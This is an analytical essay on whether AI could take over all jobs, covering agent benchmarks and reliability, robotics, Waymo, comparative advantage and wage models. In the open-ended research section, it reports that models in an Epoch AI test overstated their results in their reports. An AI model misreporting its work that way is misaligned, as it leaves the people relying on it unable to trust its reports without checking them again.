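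Even an accurate horizon of 16 hours wouldn't mean that AI can do every office task that takes a person two days. METR compares models with people who, like recent hires, are new to a project and slower than an experienced employee would be. Its tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

Outside programming, how long a task takes people may not be the right measure of how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, AI was no more likely to fail on projects that had taken people longer. For example, a skilled musician can quickly transcribe a recording, which AI still can't do, but AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Time horizons describe progress in software well, but they can't be converted into a share of all cognitive work.

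### Open-ended research

A few researchers have run open-world evaluations, which give agents long, untidy problems and have people examine the results in detail. These evaluations cover very few tasks, but they show how agents perform when nobody has tidied up the problem first. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. The agents evidently had the technical skill to carry out a study but lacked the judgement to make it worth publishing.

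*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test by Epoch AI, with a numerical result, in which models had to invent a new way of training AI. Epoch compared their methods with one that people had recently invented and the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their reports.

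The comparison was demanding because the human method was an idea that had worked, and researchers try many that don't. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short of it. The exaggerated reports seem more worrying than the low scores. A company can still use an assistant that has few good ideas, but if the assistant also misreports its results, someone has to check them again.

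METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

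OpenAI has much more data, from its own researchers' everyday use of agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

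These are tasks people actually needed done, so they are better evidence than most benchmarks. But researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and if they choose only those they expect an agent to complete, the figure overstates what agents could do across the whole job. Agents may also have improved by more than the doubling suggests, if researchers have been giving them harder tasks since March.

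In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading. He extended the chart using a general index of AI capabilities and got an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times the horizon he calculated from OpenAI's internal work, which would be about twelve minutes. The gap was still 33-fold when he compared estimates for the same models.

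A twelve-minute horizon can be consistent with agents completing nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. On METR's curve, the two results together imply a small *β*, meaning that an agent's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon would then be around two hours and the 80 per cent horizon only about twelve minutes. Agents fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, perhaps because they lack context or because nobody could have done the tasks. Naam is right that METR's figures don't carry over to everyday research, but his own figure mostly shows how rarely agents are dependable, even on small tasks.

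### Accuracy and reliability

Arvind Narayanan's team at Princeton has studied the reliability of AI because people who deploy it name reliability as their main concern. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he points out that an agent with 70 per cent accuracy might succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, or might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

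Suppose closing a company's monthly accounts takes ten steps. If an agent always succeeds at the same seven, the firm can automate those and have an accountant do the other three. If it has a 70 per cent chance of success at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets through all ten is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

The agent would finish correctly about 3 per cent of the time, and the accountant would have to check everything because nobody knows in advance where it will go wrong. If it had a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right, it would finish correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but the firm would still get a wrong set of accounts roughly once a year.

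The calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can tell when it has failed. An agent that notices every mistake and can try each step up to three times completes a step with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3 per cent, and all ten steps about 76 per cent of the time. In programming, an agent can often notice its mistakes by running tests. Extra attempts don't help an agent that mistakes its own error for a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did at Epoch.

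Real agents are consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks fell into each group could have automated a good deal of work, even though the model failed half the time overall.

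Besides consistency, Narayanan's team measured three other parts of reliability: whether an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it can tell afterwards if it did the task correctly, and whether its failures are recoverable or more like deleting a company's main database. They used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose greatly in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

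This result helps explain why firms get less from AI than its benchmark scores suggest. Unpredictability matters less where a person works alongside the AI, and it can even be useful in creative work. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. Self-driving cars, for example, do high-stakes work without supervision but can only drive.

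### Are the gaps closing?

AI is clearly improving at some cognitive work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in nine months, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven. On the Index, human judges decide whether a ring or an animation looks professional. The rise in its scores is therefore some of the best evidence against the common claim that AI improves only where a computer can check the answer.

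The improvement also seems to be broad. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of what each occupation involves. They found evidence that AI improves gradually on many tasks at once, and little evidence that it suddenly masters one narrow set of tasks after another. They included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so the result doesn't extend to work that depends on meetings or specialised software.

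Other gaps have narrowed. METR needed longer tasks because its old ones had become too easy for models, and Epoch dropped its chart task for the same reason.

It's too early to say whether the gap in judgement is closing, because researchers have only just begun to measure it. Kirgis and colleagues tested two questions once. Epoch compared models with a single human invention, and ran its two rounds of office tasks only a few weeks apart. If, in two years, models have improved greatly at programming but METR's staff still find every AI-designed test useless, that would be good evidence of a lasting weakness.

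Both sides can therefore find support in the same figures. Naam takes the data from inside OpenAI to show that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on tests far tidier than real work. The AI Futures Project gives more weight to the pace of change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues rely on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, and predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. An agent that fails at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks is far from able to replace those researchers, but the failure rate in March was more than three-quarters.

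Narayanan concludes that AI will mostly work alongside people until it becomes more reliable. He hopes that it will, and that automation will then become easier, so he doesn't treat AI's unreliability as permanent.

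## Physical work and robots

An AI that passed every test of computer work would still be unable to do the accountant's stock count, or much of what nurses, cooks and plumbers do. theahura's conclusion that no jobs would remain depends on AI doing this work too, because plumbers would still have jobs if people were still better at plumbing. Less sweeping conclusions, such as that a firm might soon need far fewer accountants, don't depend on robots.

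### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

The usual explanation is that evolution has refined animals' sensing and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so thoroughly that people use these skills without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. It feels hard because people are bad at it, and a machine may need much less computation to do it well.

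The evolutionary explanation is plausible, but it doesn't reliably predict what AI will learn next. Vision is one of the oldest skills, yet by the mid-2010s neural networks could sort photographs about as well as people, years before any program could write a decent essay. People also tend to remember the surprising cases and forget the many tasks that are easy, or hard, for both people and machines. The difference between essays and housework may have more to do with data. People had already put billions of pages of writing online, but they hadn't recorded the physical details of housework, such as how hard to grip an egg.

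### How robots learn

Many recent robots run a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into motor commands. The robot moves for a fraction of a second, checks its cameras and repeats the process. To build the model, engineers start with one that already handles text and images, then train it on records of robots at work.

The most useful training data comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, often by moving a matching pair of arms. The computer stores the camera images and the exact motor commands, so the model can learn which movement followed which view. But each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time and occupies a robot.

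Training robots in simulation is cheaper. *Are Robots the New Chatbots?* (Sexton, 2025) describes how developers build a virtual copy of a robot and train it in a simulation with realistic physics. The virtual robot can fall a million times without breaking anything, so this method has worked well for teaching robots to walk. It works less well for folding cloth or opening a stiff drawer, because simulators still model friction and soft materials poorly, so a grip learned in simulation may slip in a real kitchen.

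Video of people is more plentiful than either, but like the footage from the barbers' head cameras, it does not record force. Robot hands also rarely have the same shape as human hands.

Text is still far more abundant than robot data. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which would take someone reading day and night more than 80,000 years. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI reported having 270,000 hours of robot data, or about 31 years, one of the largest collections. The comparison is rough, since an hour of video and touch contains more information than an hour of reading. Generalist AI was adding 10,000 hours a week, so the shortage may not last.

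The hardware limit is harder to overcome. A company can offer a better language model to millions of customers on the same day. A better robot model can spread just as fast, but only to robots that already exist. Every additional robot needs its own motors, gears and battery, and someone to repair it.

### Demonstrations and deployment

A video of a robot making coffee shows that it succeeded once, perhaps after many attempts in a room where it had practised. Sexton recounts that by May 2025 companies had robots that could do basic cleaning, put away groceries and even cook, but humanoid robots still walked slowly and awkwardly.

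The company Physical Intelligence ran a more informative test in April 2025, in which robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Once that data covered about a hundred homes, the robots did roughly as well in a new home as robots that had trained in that home. This is good evidence that robots can cope with unfamiliar rooms. Long chores were still very difficult. In the BEHAVIOR contest later that year, the winning system scored 26 per cent on fifty simulated household tasks, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

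Robots improve with practice, as software does. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that letting robots learn from their own attempts and from human corrections more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures.

Robots in regular use do much narrower work. The humanoid robot maker Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent eleven months at a BMW factory, picking up metal parts and placing them for welding. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly the time a full-time employee works in eight months. Larger fleets consist mostly of specialised machines. Amazon had more than 750,000 robots in its warehouses by early 2025, according to Sexton, which mainly carried shelves and sorted products. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories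 in 2024, most of which repeat programmed movements.

Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid at $20,000, less than a year's pay for most full-time workers in rich countries. But 1X planned to have an employee steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned, so those chores would still require a human worker. Robots have probably improved since then.

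### Self-driving cars

AI has a much longer record in driving. In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry got stuck after less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public only in 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

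Safety accounts for much of this delay. Developers tested self-driving cars with a person ready to take the wheel, improved the software where the cars handled situations badly, and only then allowed them onto harder roads. Rare events, such as an erratic driver or a violent storm, are a particular problem because a car will meet many of them over its lifetime, even though each is unlikely on any one trip.

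A single accident could also undo years of work. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit two years later. Cruise, owned by General Motors, launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022 but pulled its cars off the streets the following year over its handling of an accident (Fortune, 2024).

Waymo has since grown quickly, from 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). In February 2026 it served six US metropolitan areas and announced plans for more than twenty additional cities, including London and Tokyo (Waymo, 2026). By late October it was operating in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Adding a city now takes months. In Houston, Waymo opened to people on a waiting list in February and to everyone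 in August.

The number of cars is still small. Herger (2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates for each city in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, and they add up to at least 3,600 cars in the ten largest fleets. Waymo (2025) had expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in mid-November its spokesperson was still saying "over half a million", according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Waymo's driverless mileage had kept growing, to about 6 million miles a week. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in ten thousand.

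*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the state regulator's figures for the third quarter. Nearly 48 per cent of Waymo's miles in California earned nothing because the cars had no rider aboard, up from 41 per cent in the previous quarter. Remote staff had to help the cars about four times per hundred rides. Waymo had also stopped driving on freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Alphabet's division for Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million.

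Waymo's cars appear to be much safer than human drivers in the places where they operate. The company reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its figures imply that average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving serious injury or death over that distance, while its cars had about three. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports it is legally required to file and publishes enough data for others to check the result.

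An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage. Over about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, although their rate in Austin was higher, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The cars also keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's own comparison leaves out freeways. Drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per hundred million miles, so 271 million miles is too few to draw firm conclusions about deaths.

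Narayanan and Kapoor see the long delay as an example of a "capability-reliability gap". In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that this gap also holds back AI agents in less dangerous work. An agent that books the wrong flights doesn't endanger lives, but its mistakes are still too expensive for it to learn freely from real customers.

People who hold the full-range view can argue that the delay in self-driving cars is weak evidence about what AI will eventually be able to do. The cars were supposedly always five years away, and then they arrived and turned out to be safer than people. Sexton adds that rare events should be less of a problem for household robots, because they are far lighter and slower than cars, so their mistakes do less harm.

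Sexton's point holds for tidying a living room but not for lifting a patient or carrying a pan of hot oil. Robots also have to handle thousands of objects that bend, spill or break, whereas a car mostly has to avoid touching anything.

Self-driving cars support the full-range view that AI can learn a difficult physical skill, but they also support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that this takes a long time. The two decades of development may overstate how long the next skill will take, because early developers didn't have modern neural networks. But Waymo, which has a very rich owner, has had a working service since 2020 and still drives only a tiny fraction of the miles driven in the US.

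### How much work is physical

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage survey for May 2023 allows a rough estimate of how much work is physical, though it doesn't divide jobs neatly into physical and mental ones. Transport, food preparation, production, construction, repair, cleaning, farming and healthcare support jobs accounted for about 40 per cent of employees but, because they pay less than average, only about 27 per cent of wages. The estimate includes some supervisors who work at desks, but leaves out nurses, shop assistants and police officers, who do a lot of physical work.

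If AI learned to do only desk work, people would still have a great deal to do. Physical work might even become more valuable, because cheap AI designs for buildings and medicines would be worth little until someone built or tested them. The supply of manual workers would limit what the rest of the economy could produce. Those workers wouldn't necessarily earn more, though, since millions of former office workers might compete for the same jobs. Many of the office workers couldn't switch quickly, because training as an electrician, for example, takes years.

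The best reason to expect people to keep doing some manual work is that so much of it is irregular. A plumber works in a different house every day, often inside walls that nobody has photographed, and a mistake can flood someone's kitchen. Rare situations and the risk of serious mistakes also slowed self-driving cars, and car companies had much more data than is available for plumbing.

### Whether AI would soon solve robotics

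The other side's best argument is that robots' bodies are already better than the software that controls them. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University presented Mobile ALOHA, a two-armed robot on wheels that cost about $32,000. When a person controlled it, it could cook a meal and do laundry. If a person can do these chores with cheap motors and simple grippers, the main thing missing is a better controller. An AI that had mastered all desk work would be very good at writing the software and designing the experiments needed to build one.

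Such an AI would still need data on how real objects behave, because it couldn't work out everything by thinking. It could collect much of that data in closed factories and test kitchens, where a robot can drop plates repeatedly without hurting anyone. Car companies also had closed test tracks, but they eventually had to learn how people behave on public roads. Robots would probably master warehouses and factories well before hospitals and homes.

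In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought estimate how fast robot production could grow once AI can do all mental work. They argue that AI could first raise physical output tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robots could then replace those workers, and a fully automated system of factories could build a copy of itself about once a year with existing technology.

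At that rate, a million capable robots would become 128 million after seven years, roughly the number of full-time workers in the United States. Carmakers could build the first million fairly quickly by converting some of their factories. They build about 90 million vehicles a year, and a humanoid robot weighs about a twentieth as much as a car.

A doubling time of one year is optimistic, because it requires robots to do every job in the supply chain, including mining metals and repairing other robots. If a few of those jobs still needed people, the number of available workers would limit how fast production could grow. New mines and power stations also need permits. While AI was directing human workers, demand for manual labour would probably rise, so builders and machinists might do very well just before robots began to replace them.

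## Whether any jobs would be left if AI could do everything

Builders and machinists might do well while robots were scarce, but they would need other work once robots were plentiful. theahura argues that there would be none, because AI would take the new jobs as well as the old ones. The argument is a proof by induction, meaning that the same step repeats for every new round of jobs:

1. There are some number of jobs.
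2. If AI does a job better than a person, AI ends up doing that job.
3. AI does everything better than a person.
4. So AI ends up doing all the jobs there are.
5. If this creates new jobs, steps 2 and 3 apply to them too, so AI ends up doing those as well.
6. So people have no jobs left, however many new ones appear.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts steps 2 and 3 must accept the conclusion. It is aimed at people who expect AI to create new work, as factory machines created jobs in maintenance and computing. theahura also thinks this history is less comforting than it sounds, since there were fewer new jobs than old ones and many people couldn't retrain for them.

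According to theahura, people object to step 3, the claim about coverage. The argument depends just as much on step 2, the claim about replacement, and whether that claim holds depends on employers, customers and laws as well as on AI.

### Comparative advantage

Step 2 isn't even true of human workers. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) describes a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He still pays the secretary to type, because doing it himself would take time away from deals.

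The secretary has a comparative advantage at typing, which means giving up less of other output to do it. Someone who is worse than AI at everything still has a comparative advantage at something, unless AI is better at every task by exactly the same factor. Suppose an AI unit and a person can each write reports or teach lessons:

| | Reports per hour | Lessons per hour | Reports given up per lesson |
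|---|---|---|---|
| AI unit | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI unit is a hundred times better than a person at reports and ten times better at lessons. If a town wants fifty lessons, the AI unit could teach them in an hour, but it would write a hundred fewer reports. Ten people could teach the same lessons in an hour and give up only ten reports, so the town gets ninety more reports if the people teach.

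Comparative advantage settles who teaches, but not how much teaching pays. If the AI unit rents for $1,000 an hour, each of its lessons costs $20, so a person who teaches five lessons an hour can earn up to $100. If the rent falls to $1, an AI lesson costs 2 cents and the person can earn at most 10 cents an hour. In general, if customers don't care who teaches them,

*w* ≤ *r* × *h*/*a*

where *w* is the person's hourly wage, *r* is the AI unit's hourly rent, and *h* and *a* are the numbers of lessons that the person and the AI unit can teach in an hour. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, derives a similar result for a whole economy.

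An hour's pay of ten cents buys five AI lessons or ten AI reports, as much as $100 bought before. The person is worse off only if some necessities, such as food and housing, don't become cheaper along with AI's work.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that wages could eventually fall below what people need to live on, because AI systems will compete with people for limited land and energy. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve and employers would have to pay the remaining ones more. With AI, employers wouldn't have to raise wages, because AI could do the work for less than a person needs to live on. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100, though he thinks they might rise for many years first.

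Smith replies that AI's time won't necessarily become cheap. The more AI there is, the richer society becomes, and the more people will pay for AI's most valuable work. In his example, the same computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but people gain more by using it for engineering and letting the human see the patients.

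The evidence on prices is mixed. In a June 2026 conversation with Patel, the economist Philip Trammell described Moore's law, the long fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. Patel pointed out that an H100, a popular AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because better models had made its time more valuable. But even if rents held steady, wages could still fall. If better software made the AI unit a hundred times faster at the same $1,000 rent, an AI lesson would cost 20 cents and the human teacher could earn at most $1 an hour.

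When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he stressed that well-paid jobs are only a possibility and depend on some limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of chips. A shortage of energy would not be enough, because people need energy too. Horses had a comparative advantage at pulling things, but people got rid of most of them once the land and care they needed had more profitable uses. Smith therefore favours laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy, so his case for human jobs depends partly on governments passing such laws.

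The example also leaves out the time and effort of working together. Patel suggested it would be hard to fit people into a production process built for AI systems that think thousands of times faster and communicate in their own code. If the AI unit spent six minutes of each hour managing the human teacher, it would teach five fewer lessons, which is as many as the teacher adds.

Comparative advantage refutes step 2 as theahura words it, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can earn enough to live on. theahura could say instead that AI will take every job it can do for less than a person needs to live on. People might then have to live on something other than wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off even if wages collapse, because they would have other income, such as returns on investments.

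### Work that people want a person to do

The limit on wages doesn't apply if customers won't accept AI as a substitute. A parent who wants a human teacher for her child might pay $100 an hour even if an AI lesson costs 2 cents.

theahura accepts that AI can't be human and that some people will always pay for human work, but compares this demand to honeymooners buying hand-stitched hats in Bali and calls it "basically a rounding error" in the global economy. On this view, people want authenticity much less than they want quality, and they don't care who makes the things they need.

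The best argument that jobs would remain comes from Alex Imas's *What will be scarce?*. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, expects spending to move towards a "relational sector", where customers pay partly for the person doing the work. He includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality, and says these kinds of work employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, almost a third of all workers there. He notes that Starbucks tried to run its cafes with more automation and fewer staff, decided that this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

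Imas also describes an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44 per cent if a person had made it, but by only 21 per cent if AI was involved. This supports his view that AI makes things seem easy to replace, though it is weaker evidence about jobs such as nursing than about goods such as hand-stitched hats.

50 million is probably far too high an estimate of the jobs that would survive. Hospitals employ nurses today because no machine can do everything nurses do, so we can't infer from the number of nurses what patients would choose if one could. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected data on how much people would pay to keep a person in each job. But he also pointed out that one human task may be enough to preserve a job. A doctor might leave the paperwork to AI and still be paid to deliver the diagnosis and support the patient.

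Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. Participants supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations with current AI, and 58 per cent when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than people. They still opposed automating a small group that included clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Much of the resistance to automation therefore disappeared once people accepted theahura's assumption about ability. What people say in a survey may also differ from what they would do if a human therapist cost a hundred times as much as an AI one.

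Trammell, who disagrees with Imas about the long run, nevertheless shows how even a mild preference for human work could become very important. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines someone whose satisfaction *u* depends on how much she consumes of machine-made goods, *K*, and of human work, *L*:

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

Machine-made goods can give her up to ten units of satisfaction, and human work only one. But she gains less from each additional machine-made good, while the supply of human work stays fixed. If *L* is 1 and prices reflect the value to her of one more unit of each, human work takes up about 12 per cent of her spending when *K* is 2, 52 per cent when *K* is 5, and 99 per cent when *K* is 10.

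Trammell doubts that this will happen, because people keep inventing new things to buy, such as cars and smartphones, and this raises the limit of ten. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago, not foreseeing such inventions, might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. But arts, entertainment and recreation still make up only 1.1 per cent of the US economy.

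Human services also take up the customer's time, which becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. Trammell argues that people who prefer Waymo's driverless cars wouldn't take an Uber even if it were free.

Imas replies that machine-made goods replaced craftsmen's work when most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods. As people get richer, they may return to human work. The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the gap is much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answers that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human-made things since the Dark Ages. People have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet they still spend almost nothing on human performers.

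Trammell's reply is convincing for singers, but less so for nurses and teachers, who provide a much larger share of what people buy. He thinks their jobs have lasted because machines couldn't do them, and nobody can test this until machines can do them. The estimate from theahura still looks too low, since it is based on souvenirs and leaves out care.

A large human sector would also need customers with money. Patel pointed out that people who serve one another would spend part of their income on machine-made goods, but the machines would never buy a coffee from a human barista. Teachers and therapists could therefore make a living only if enough customers had income from investments or the government.

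### Work that the law reserves for people

Governments can also keep people in jobs that customers would give to AI. Imas told Patel that licensing rules and the need for someone to take responsibility would keep lawyers in work for reasons unrelated to their ability. Such laws can last a long time. New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks in 1949 and kept the ban for more than seventy years, although drivers elsewhere filled theirs without trouble. Oregon dropped a similar ban in 2023.

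A law that reserves a task for people may still save very few jobs. If accounts need a human signature, one accountant could replace ten by signing what AI prepares. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of rules that require a person to approve every AI decision. They expect that either the person will approve decisions without properly checking them, or the system will lose out to a less safe one without the requirement. Staffing rules protect more jobs. For example, if the law limits how many children one adult may look after, a nursery has to keep hiring as it grows.

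### Specifying and overseeing AI

Narayanan and Kapoor place more hope in the work of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. They say anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much effort it takes to specify exactly what you want. People could oversee a system without approving every decision it makes, by auditing it before anyone uses it, watching for unusual behaviour, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

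In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says this shift has begun in software engineering. AI has sped up coding, but coding was only about a third of the work. Engineers still have to decide what to build and understand it well enough to take responsibility for it. He compares this to the change from rowing boats to modern ships, which have no rowers but may have dozens of specialised roles for steering and navigation.

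theahura's reply is that AI could manage other AIs too. Imas, who is much more optimistic about human work, also expects jobs monitoring AI to be temporary. Narayanan's main reason for disagreeing is that deciding what to build and evaluating the result are hard to automate. That is a reason to doubt step 3 of the induction, and it gives no help if AI really does everything better.

Some human oversight might remain useful even then. An AI that checks another AI may share its weaknesses, as the AI judge of freelance projects did. A person makes different mistakes, so a human check could be worth paying for until people have good evidence that they can trust the AI. Someone would also have to decide what the AI is for, but doing that as its customer or owner isn't a job.

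Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep moving to new tasks as machines take over the old ones. Smith notes, for example, that nobody worked in "digital media marketing" in 1950. People have been able to move so far because existing machines couldn't do the new tasks. If AI could do each new task as soon as someone thought of it, people would keep the work only until organisations handed it over to AI.

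A rough calculation shows how many jobs that delay might support. Imas says that six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940, so new kinds of work have added somewhat less than 1 per cent of all jobs each year. If people kept each new kind of work for five years before AI took it over, new work would employ only about 4 per cent of workers at any time, rising to more than a fifth if they kept it for thirty years. AI might lead people to invent new work faster, so the proportion could be higher.

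### Whether competition would push people out

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in charge of AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was more cautious than Cruise and Uber and did much better. But Waymo still removed the driver once it was safe to do so, and other careful companies could reach the same point. Market forces favour removing a human overseer once she causes more mistakes than she catches.

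Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from start to finish. They expect the risks to discourage this, but those risks would shrink as AI became more reliable. If AI did everything better than people, including oversight, most jobs overseeing it would probably last only where the law required them.

Competition between companies needn't undermine such laws. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of mining, steamboats and meatpacking, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. If the law requires every accountancy firm in a country to employ human accountants, none can undercut the others by using only AI.

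Competition between countries is harder to control. A country that required human engineers might lose its machinery exports to one that didn't. But it would lose much less trade by requiring human judges or childcare workers, because people rarely import those services. It would have to pay more for them, which a country made rich by AI could afford. Jobs reserved for people therefore seem more likely to last in local services than in export industries.

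Voters might also defend these laws. Imas told Patel that even a two-percentage-point rise in unemployment changes politics completely, and AI that could do every job would threaten far more people's jobs than that. Narayanan hopes politics will also prevent AI from owning and running companies, though he concedes that keeping people in control might become impossible in some distant future.

Trammell thinks that all such restrictions are temporary. He told Patel that people have organised their politics in many ways, from bands of hunter-gatherers to empires, and that more efficient systems run by AI would probably outcompete the rest. That may be true in the long run, but the changes he describes took thousands of years. A law that lasted as long as New Jersey's ban on self-service petrol could protect someone's job for a whole career, even if it was temporary by his standard.

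## Growth and wages under partial and complete automation

Laws that reserve some jobs for people also affect people outside those jobs. In many economists' models, wages in an economy that still needs people for 1 per cent of its tasks are very different from wages in one that doesn't need them at all. These models are theahura's best support for treating whether AI can do everything people can do as the central question, though in some of them wages collapse well before AI reaches that point.

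### The last task

Suppose an economy makes only bicycles. Each bicycle takes a hundred tasks of equal length, all of them necessary, and one person can do all hundred in a day. If AI takes over ninety of the tasks at negligible cost and people move to the other ten, each person can finish ten bicycles a day. In general, with *L* workers and a fraction *a* of the tasks automated, daily output is

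*Y* = *L*/(1 − *a*)

Output is ten times its starting level when AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, and a hundred times when it does 99 per cent. At 100 per cent the formula no longer applies, because the number of workers no longer limits how many bicycles the economy can make.

Until then, wages rise as fast as output. Human work is the only thing in short supply, so employers compete for it, and workers receive nearly everything the economy makes. When AI does 99 of the tasks, a worker earns about a hundred bicycles a day.

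Then AI learns the last task. An AI system that works as fast as a person can now build one bicycle a day without help, so renting it costs about one bicycle a day. No employer will pay a person more than that for the same work. The worker's pay, which doubled when AI went from 98 tasks to 99, falls by 99 per cent when it goes from 99 to 100.

The example assumes that AI systems are plentiful, that people can switch to the remaining tasks, and that every task is indispensable. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions and found very different results for wages.

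### Weak links

A weak link is a task that others depend on and that limits total output when it lags. In the bicycle economy every task is a weak link, since frames are useless without wheels. Real economies are more flexible, and economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another, and when it is 1 or above, no task is essential.

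Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built a model for values of σ between 0 and 1. If machines for the automated tasks are unlimited, it gives

*Y* = *L*(1 − *a*)^(−1/(1 − σ))

which is the bicycle formula when σ is 0. The table shows output as a multiple of its level without automation.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
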